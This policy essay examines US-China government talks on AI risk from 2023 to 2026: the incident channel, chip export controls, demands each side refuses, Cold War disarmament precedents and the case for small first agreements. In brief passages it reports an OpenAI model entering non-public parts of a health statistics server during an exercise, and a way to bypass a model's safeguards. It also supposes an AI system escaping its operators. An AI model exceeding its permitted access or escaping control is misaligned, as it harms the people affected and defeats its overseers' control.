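# Whether US-China talks on AI can start with a small first agreement

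## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

The governments of the United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have talked on and off about its dangers since 2023. The talks lapsed after 2024 and resumed in 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings produced a regular dialogue, a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and an understanding, which only the American side has described, that humans should take part in major military decisions. None of this limits what AI either country may build. People who want the two governments to restrain their competition disagree about whether such modest steps make real limits easier to reach or use up the time available to negotiate them.

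### Some terms, and a scale of commitments

In an arms race, rivals build up their weapons chiefly because the other is doing so, and both can end up poorer and no safer. The term fits AI loosely, since most AI systems are commercial products, and some Chinese scholars dislike it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks talk of an "AI race" feeds mistrust and shifts incentives away from safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

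The security dilemma explains how such a race can begin between states that want only to be safe. One state takes a step to protect itself. Its rival sees the new capability but not the motive and responds in kind, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes the AI competition as one in which the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the more insecurity both may create, unless they adopt shared guardrails.

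A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting its forces or technology. Xiao warns that one country might mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack.

Governments can commit themselves on AI to very different degrees. From weakest to strongest, the main possibilities are these:

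1. Dialogue. Officials meet and exchange views, and owe each other nothing beyond attendance.
2. Joint statement. Both governments declare the same principle in public, so that each pays some price in reputation for dropping it.
3. Incident channel. Each side has a known way to warn the other when an AI system has done something dangerous.
4. Advance notification. Each side must tell the other before it takes some specified step, for instance releasing a model above a certain level of capability.
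5. Shared testing methods. Each side shows the other how it checks its models for dangerous abilities.
6. Declared computing power. Each side states how many advanced AI chips it has and where they are. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, takes a great many of them.
7. Verified limits. The two sides cap what they train or deploy, and each has some means of checking that the other is keeping to the cap.

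The order is approximate, since a joint statement on a grave matter could bind a government more tightly than a hotline that nobody answers. But governments have to give up more further down the list. The early items take time and words, the later ones require sharing secrets, and the last requires giving up capability.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

President Joe Biden and Xi first agreed on 15 November 2023, in Woodside, California, that their governments would hold talks on the risks of AI. The talks took place only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, while a diplomat, the head of the foreign ministry's North America department, led China's delegation. The Americans came to discuss the technical risks of advanced systems and Chinese misuse of AI, but the Chinese used the session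 to protest against American restrictions on their industry. The two governments issued separate accounts of the meeting.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which puts it at the level of a joint statement. It covers only the decision to launch, not the software that might detect an incoming missile, rank targets or advise the person who decides. It also required little change, since neither government had announced any plan to hand that decision to a machine. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, regards the commitment as a foundation. In the essays that aisafetychina summarises, Sun proposes extending it to Britain, France and Russia, and adding detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a total ban on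 AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic.

It is hard to know how much the Geneva dialogue contributed to the nuclear statement in Lima, which matters to anyone hoping that one small step will lead to another. aisafetychina credits the dialogue with producing the statement, and the order of events is consistent with that. But American officials had publicly asked Beijing for such a declaration before the Geneva delegations met, and it was the two presidents who eventually made it.

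Officials did not meet on AI again until about 22 months after Lima and 28 months after the Geneva session. In the meantime, the United States changed presidents, and Trump escalated a trade war with China. Xi still named AI as an area where the two countries could work together when he met Trump in October 2025, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

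### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. He and Xi issued no joint statement (AsiaNews, *Trump and Xi in Beijing*, 2026), so each government described the AI result in its own way. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said their purpose was to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which include terrorist and criminal groups.

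China followed with its own confirmation on 19 May, in much less detail. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. Guo spoke of AI's development and governance in general terms and mentioned no agenda.

That promise is the first agreement of the resumed talks, meaning the earliest AI commitment, however weak, that both governments state publicly and that could lead to later ones. It ranks lowest on the scale, but one contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, published at Stanford University, still counted the start of institution-building among the summit's profound, if less eye-catching, achievements.

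Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. Yicai's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026) reported that in late July China's foreign ministry was still saying it was ready to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first session took place during trade negotiations in New York, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first under that mechanism, but the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva. The American side came to New York with a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that count as national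 security threats (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

Bessent led the US delegation this time, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations, led the Chinese one. Both have direct access to their presidents, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But AI is now discussed alongside tariffs and soybeans, and a dispute over either could presumably stop the AI talks too.

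After Xi's visit of 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House used "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI in general. Trump prefers that name because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American sentences on AI in full. CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) carried the Chinese list, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave an English version of the AI item. The two texts appear side by side below.

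| Item | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agreed to establish" it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on SI's risks and benefits | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next session | An "exchange" by November 2026 | The next round of the dialogue in November 2026 |
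| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one, for "SI incidents" | Both agreed to establish one, for "AI-related incidents" |
| Vocabulary | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

The two lists agree on substance, closely enough to suggest that officials had negotiated the wording. Both give the same purpose for the dialogue and make the same promise of a channel. However, the American phrase about an "exchange" by November is looser than the Chinese one, and a conversation between the presidents might satisfy it. The two sides also differ on vocabulary. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about "super intelligence" on 26 September, the ministry replied that China took the American position seriously and respected the American term, and that the parties could go on discussing the matter and seek consensus, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*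 (2026). The ministry thus politely declined to confirm the agreement that the White House had announced.

AI was seventh of the eight points on the Chinese list, after drug enforcement and before the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo. According to a separate line below the list, the two militaries would sign, as soon as possible, a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention. The memorandum would be a familiar kind of military confidence-building measure, and the published line does not link it to AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the Chinese text as light on details.

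Neither list covers the speed of AI development. In the Chinese coverage, China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) came closest. It published remarks to state radio by Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, who said the two countries have both the ability and the responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI development. In Washington, by contrast, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

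### The incident channel and the November round

The channel is the most concrete result of 2026 and the first to go beyond discussion and statements of principle, but how it will work is mostly unknown. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after receiving an alert.

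Accounts of the arrangement differ. In the official texts, the two governments promise a "communication channel", which either side may use or ignore. Bessent has described a direct way for each government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. In CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识 向世界释放哪些信号？* (2026), Da Wei, who directs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, called it a mechanism for reporting incidents and singled it out as especially important. If Bessent and Da are right, each government is at least expected to report its own side's failures. That is considerably more demanding than having a channel available, because the country that had the accident would rather keep quiet.

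A recent case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have seen an American system inside a government network, and an early call from Washington might have prevented the worst interpretation. Yet the event might not have met the threshold the Americans had proposed, a "national security threat", and the published texts set no threshold. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

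On the scale, then, both governments have committed themselves to an incident channel, but neither has shown that one is working.

Public accounts also leave it unclear whether officials held a working session for the dialogue's November round. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Such an exchange would have extended the talks to shared testing methods. As of 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for the round. Neither China's readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions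 the dialogue or an exchange on testing. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the round.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes three versions of the understanding from that interview. Bessent first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

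The three versions are different rules. A drone that chose and struck a target with no operator would break the first. Under the last, once a commander had ordered an offensive, every drone in it could pick its own targets. Two of the three versions contain the word "major", so the narrower reading seems more likely, though Bessent did not define the word. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who spends four seconds approving a machine's recommendation would meet it.

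China's readout does not mention the understanding, so it cannot settle the scope. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". That sentence is about AI in general and does not mention armed forces. It also records only what Xi urged, whereas the readout uses the word "agreed" for an action plan for the overall relationship. Xi had already spoken of keeping AI under human control at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account also has Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump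 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

So China's published words are compatible with what Bessent said but do not confirm it. The omission by itself proves little, because the readout also leaves out the incident channel, which Beijing had openly accepted two months before. The September episode over vocabulary is a stronger reason for caution. The White House announced a shared term, and Beijing said only that it respected the term. Another reason is that a finance minister announced this rule for armed forces on a business channel. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the rule would work.

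For now, Shenzhen ranks below Lima, where both governments put the commitment in writing. If Beijing itself repeats the rule, Shenzhen will count as a joint statement, and a broader one than Lima because it would cover more than nuclear weapons.

In Shenzhen, the two presidents also took different positions on AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

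### What is due in Miami

As of 6 December, Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, when the United States hosts the summit of the G20, the group of major economies, at Trump's Doral golf club in Miami. The known agenda is trade. The two sides still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of a tariff truce, which they extended by two months in September. AsiaOne's report on the unfinished items lists nothing on AI. Bessent spoke of approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

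The wider summit is unlikely to produce progress on AI, because Washington has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. Any result would have to come from the two presidents' own meeting. The easiest would be a statement from China that matches Bessent's, with or without the word "major". A written definition of an incident would take more work, but it would do more to make the channel usable for officials in an emergency.

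## Demands each side is known to refuse, and why governments make them

The two governments could agree on an incident channel because each would rather have one than not. The bargaining range is the set of all such agreements, meaning those that both sides prefer to having no agreement. It is easiest to picture as a line. Every point is a possible deal, and from left to right the deals get better for the United States and worse for China:

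```
best for China ---- US limit ==== BARGAINING RANGE ==== China's limit ---- best for the US
```

Each government has a limit beyond which it would rather walk away than make a deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the US sells AI chips to China in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. The US would sell up to 500,000 chips a year, and China would admit inspectors for no fewer than 300,000. Any figure in between would leave both better off than no deal. If China's minimum were 700,000, no figure would satisfy both, however skilful the negotiators.

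Each government's limits depend on what it expects to happen if the talks fail, so a chip shortage, a serious accident or an election can change them. Adding another issue to the talks can also make a deal possible where none was before, if each side gives way on what it cares about less.

A demand outside the range is an impossible demand in the strict sense only if its maker expects a refusal and the other side knows that. Several of the demands below do not meet this definition because neither government has publicly made them. They come from company heads and scholars, or follow from what officials say they want. They still help to show where each government's limit lies.

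### What China wants and the United States refuses

The clearest case is the US export controls that have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Beijing has wanted to reopen this subject more consistently than any other. But US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the September talks in New York excluded both the chip and the equipment controls.

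Two months later the US tightened the controls. The Commerce Department filed a new rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule deals mainly with rented computing power. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may still be able to use them over the internet, for instance in a Malaysian data centre. Exporters now need a licence to supply data centres anywhere that provide companies based in China with more than a set amount of computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, far fewer than it takes to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned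 buyers.

On 17 November, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

The rule came from officials with a stake in the talks. Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule also had a domestic motive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, which includes allegations of spying.

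Still, the American refusal has never been total. In 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, to around ten Chinese companies, which could buy up to 75,000 each. Under the terms, the US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three research assistants at Fudan University's centre for AI governance. In November, according to AsiaOne, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China and said the H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could license.

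China objects to the controls but has been slow to buy the chips they allow. The Fudan analysis gives several reasons. American testing raises fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and accepting the terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. China also needs American chips less than it did, since Chinese-made AI accelerators took more than 41 percent of the domestic market in 2025. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that leading Chinese AI companies want the computing power, while security officials want American chips to be a stopgap at most.

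A complete end to the controls looks unattainable for now. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead, and a House committee has advanced a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Individual licences and their conditions look much more negotiable.

China's lack of access to the strongest American models is a newer grievance. Before the May summit, the American laboratory Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack and defence abilities. Lee reports that Chinese officials were sceptical at first, then began to worry that American firms could build such tools, keep China from using them and leave Chinese networks exposed. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) likewise describes a government that publicly promotes open AI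 but privately fears one closed American model.

In June the US government went further and told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). But American AI companies still officially bar users in China.

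Neither government's list of summit results mentions a Chinese request for access, and Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models. Beijing seems to need protection from these models more than use of them, which leaves some room for a deal. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggests in the DigiChina forum that Washington consider putting China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. For example, American officials could warn China about software flaws that a model had found, without handing over the model.

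### What the United States might ask and China would refuse

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Bessent has said the talks should keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, so limits on such releases would be a natural American request. So far, these limits are only a topic for discussion. Before the New York session, Bessent said he expected it to cover "both open and closed weight models", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*.

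China would have a lot to lose, because its companies compete with richer American rivals partly by giving good models away. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan warned in May against using AI security as a catch-all reason to treat open-source models as a security matter.

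But Beijing may restrict some of these models for its own reasons. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026) cites a Reuters report that officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting access to the country's most advanced models. MacCarthy says China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. If so, the two governments may end up with similar policies without any agreement. A public American demand could make that less likely, since Chinese leaders would not want to be seen giving in to it.

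Intrusive inspection would put foreign officials, or instruments they trust, inside laboratories and data centres. Neither government has publicly proposed it, so the evidence that they would refuse is indirect. Cai says China would not accept being brought under review or compliance frameworks that the United States alone defines. The suspicion over American testing of H200 chips, which China has not yet installed, also suggests that it would refuse inspection. American officials would presumably be just as unwilling to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI.

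China does accept some inspection. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it admits international inspectors to its chemical industry under rules that apply to every member. In September 2026 the head of the convention's inspection body and diplomats from 12 countries also toured sites in north-eastern China, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026). That visit is weaker evidence because the weapons there were ones Japan had abandoned, so China had few secrets to protect. These cases suggest that Chinese officials would object less to inspection under common rules than to inspection on American terms. But an AI laboratory holds commercial and military secrets that a chemical plant usually does not.

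The demand for a slowdown that would leave China in second place has drawn the angriest response. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

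Chinese critics object both to unequal terms, as Xiang does, and to slowing down at all. A slowdown that came with looser chip controls, or that bound the leading country more tightly, might answer the first objection. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, raised the second at a Hong Kong forum on 2 December, saying that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao thinks regulation should make AI systems trustworthy instead of holding the technology back. Better terms would not satisfy Gao, although new evidence of danger might.

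The pause is not an American government demand. Trump dismissed the idea in September and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The Chinese commerce ministry had treated an executive's essay as evidence of American policy, though the American president rejected the essay's main proposal.

### How Chinese officials and scholars see the talks

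Despite these refusals, Guo said on 28 September that China was willing to continue exchanges through the AI dialogue on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo added that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. That implies another demand Washington is likely to refuse, since the White House opposes any move towards global governance.

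China has also built its own forum. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2026 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The other founders include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi described it as a response to the call of the Global South, the poorer countries that have had little say over AI. The organization gives Beijing an alternative forum if talks with Washington stall, but it also makes it awkward for China to settle the rules privately with the United States. Cai has warned against letting AI governance become a closed club of a few technological powers.

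Chinese scholars mostly expect the talks to move slowly. Scholars at Fudan predict phased, technical consultations on chips, with no sweeping relaxation of the controls. They call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. They read Bessent's focus on non-state actors as a way to set aside the two countries' military and intelligence rivalry and focus on a shared threat. They are warier of his wish to put "U.S. values" into AI practices and then "roll those out to the world", which they see as a bid to write the rules for everyone. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing foreign policy think tank, is more urgent. It warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argues that only China and the United States have the means to lead an effective response.

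### Why make a demand that will fail?

A government may make a demand it expects the other side to refuse because it wants to impress people at home. Officials who ask for an end to "economic coercion", or for limits on Chinese models, look tough whether or not they succeed. However, domestic politics can also push leaders towards modest requests. Liu (2026) argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* that, before the Beijing summit, Trump wanted visible results to show voters in the November midterm elections. A president who wants such results has reason to ask for things that China will grant.

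A refusal also lets the proposer blame its rival, by telling other countries that it offered restraint and was turned down. A government can also use an expected refusal to excuse its own inaction. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). His argument depends on China refusing to stop too, though no American official had asked it to.

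A more calculated motive is to stall, because engineers keep working while diplomats argue over a proposal that will never pass. A country that is behind may want time to catch up, and one that is ahead may want time to extend its lead.

The remaining motives are compatible with wanting a deal. A negotiator may open by asking for more than it expects to get, so that it has something to concede later. If Beijing asks for an end to all chip controls, a licence for a better chip looks like a compromise. A negotiator may also make a demand to see how the other side refuses it. A refusal on principle suggests a fixed limit, while a complaint about terms suggests that better terms might work.

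A government can have several of these motives at once, since its officials may support the same proposal for different reasons. Making demands the other side is known to refuse also harms other talks, because officials who expect a rival's proposals to be traps will treat a sincere one as a trap too. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes, dismissed the American slowdown proposals on these grounds, saying that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

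### The "joker" and the Baruch Plan

The political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee gave the classic account of such proposals in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962). They found that the United States and the Soviet Union built their disarmament plans after 1945 in the same way. Most of a plan consisted of measures with wide public appeal, such as a ban on the atomic bomb or a cut in armies, but it also contained at least one clause that the rival could not accept, which Spanier and Nogee called the "joker". The rival then had to reject the whole plan, and the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament.

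The Baruch Plan fits this thesis well. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

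The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the draft behind the Baruch Plan, had proposed the international authority without the clauses on punishment and the veto, which Baruch insisted on adding. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the draft, later wrote that the punishment clause added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance. The Soviet Union usually lost votes at the United Nations and relied on its veto for protection. The plan would also have opened a closed country to foreign inspectors and stopped the Soviet bomb project while the Americans still had bombs.

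Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the steps in the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any to destroy, and it would have had no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. The Soviet Union was building one, and tested it in August 1949.

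Each plan therefore contained a demand the other side could not accept, and each let the government proposing it claim to be the one that wanted to abolish the bomb. At the end of December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and there was no agreement.

Baruch may still have wanted his plan to succeed. He argued that a treaty without penalties would be worthless, and the United States was offering to give up its monopoly. The demands Moscow was known to refuse may not have prevented a deal, either. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and Truman did not intend to surrender American bombs before control was secure. If neither leader would have moved on that point, no deal would have been acceptable to both, and a plan without the veto clause would have failed too. The Soviet position did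 shift somewhat in June 1947, when Soviet diplomats proposed regular international inspection of atomic plants, but Western governments judged the proposal too weak.

### Bluff or opening bid?

Outsiders often cannot tell an impossible demand from a hard opening position, because the proposal can be worded identically in both cases. The proposer's response when the rival gives way is better evidence. In May 1955 the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted much of what Western governments had asked for, including their proposed limits on the size of armies. That September the United States suspended all its earlier disarmament positions. American officials may have been counting on a Soviet refusal, but they also had a respectable reason to reconsider, since both sides by then admitted that inspectors might not find hidden bombs.

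A government may also eventually accept a demand that once seemed impossible. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled all its comparable missiles, most of which were already in place. Secretary of State Alexander Haig thought that Moscow would never accept, and many critics assumed that the offer was meant to be refused. Six years later Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated such missiles on both sides. It also allowed American inspectors into Soviet missile sites, although Soviet leaders had resisted intrusive inspection for decades, including in the talks on a nuclear test ban.

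It is similarly unclear why the H200 licences led to few orders. China had protested against the chip controls, and the United States relaxed them a little. Perhaps the protests were mainly for show. Perhaps the revenue share and the American testing made the offer unacceptable, as the Fudan paper suggests, or Chinese leaders decided that their own chip industry mattered more. Offering the same chip on easier terms would help to separate these explanations, but the United States has not done so yet.

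## The case for starting small

Today, at least one of the two governments would refuse any demand to end the chip controls, admit foreign inspectors to laboratories or accept a slowdown that keeps China in second place. Advocates of a small first agreement would set such demands aside and begin with something both governments already want. They argue that the two countries share some of the dangers of AI, that a narrow agreement about those dangers is possible now, that the working contacts it creates will outlast it, and that in time the governments will be able to negotiate over issues that are too hard for them today.

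### Shared dangers and a narrow agreement

AI can hurt a country without any hostile government behind it. Singer argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that someone can misuse a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause a catastrophe anywhere. In a ChinaTalk podcast from the same week in May, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, host Jordan Schneider imagined a Chinese lab, nine months behind the Americans, building a model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos. By then the rest of the world might have repaired its software, leaving Chinese water plants among the easiest targets for extortion.

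Chinese institutions have put some of these dangers in writing. A national standards committee updated its AI safety framework in September 2025 to cover loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called its results similar to his company's.

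It is less certain that the two governments fear the same people. On the podcast, Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested in what he called a "half-baked take" that Americans expect foreign terrorists to attack them, while Chinese officials see terrorism mainly as a domestic problem and worry more about the United States. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, disagreed. He argued that the Communist Party plans obsessively for the worst case, so its relative calm about AI-assisted weapons must reflect doubts about how much AI adds to what attackers can already do. American test results could change minds in Beijing if Gewirtz is right, but if Sheehan is right, they would show a danger that Chinese officials expect to fall mostly on other countries.

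Fear of losing control of AI may give Beijing a stronger motive. An AI system that escaped its operators and caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the party probably expects such a system to come from an American lab that is rushing. Chinese officials would then have selfish reasons to find out what the Americans are doing to prevent it.

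According to aisafetychina, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends "narrow, issue-specific areas where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". Her examples include exercises in which officials work through an imagined AI emergency, and talks about what each side's terms mean. Unclear terms are an obstacle to agreement. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat now at the research organisation GovAI, points out that when Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean keeping users safe or protecting Chinese technology against foreign threats.

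The September deal on an incident channel is the best evidence that the US and China can reach narrow agreements, though it does not show how many more are possible.

### Contacts that last

Unofficial talks between experts or former officials, called Track II dialogues, have proved durable. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy says that it and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds on AI since October 2019 and produced three reports on terminology. The series has continued through two changes of American president. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* emphasises the advantage of letting participants explore a subject before their governments have fully worked out positions on it.

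Official contacts have done worse. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue begun in Geneva but found little interest, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Asia Society analysis attributes the poor results to the choice of offices, which had neither the technical capacity to assess frontier models nor authority over them.

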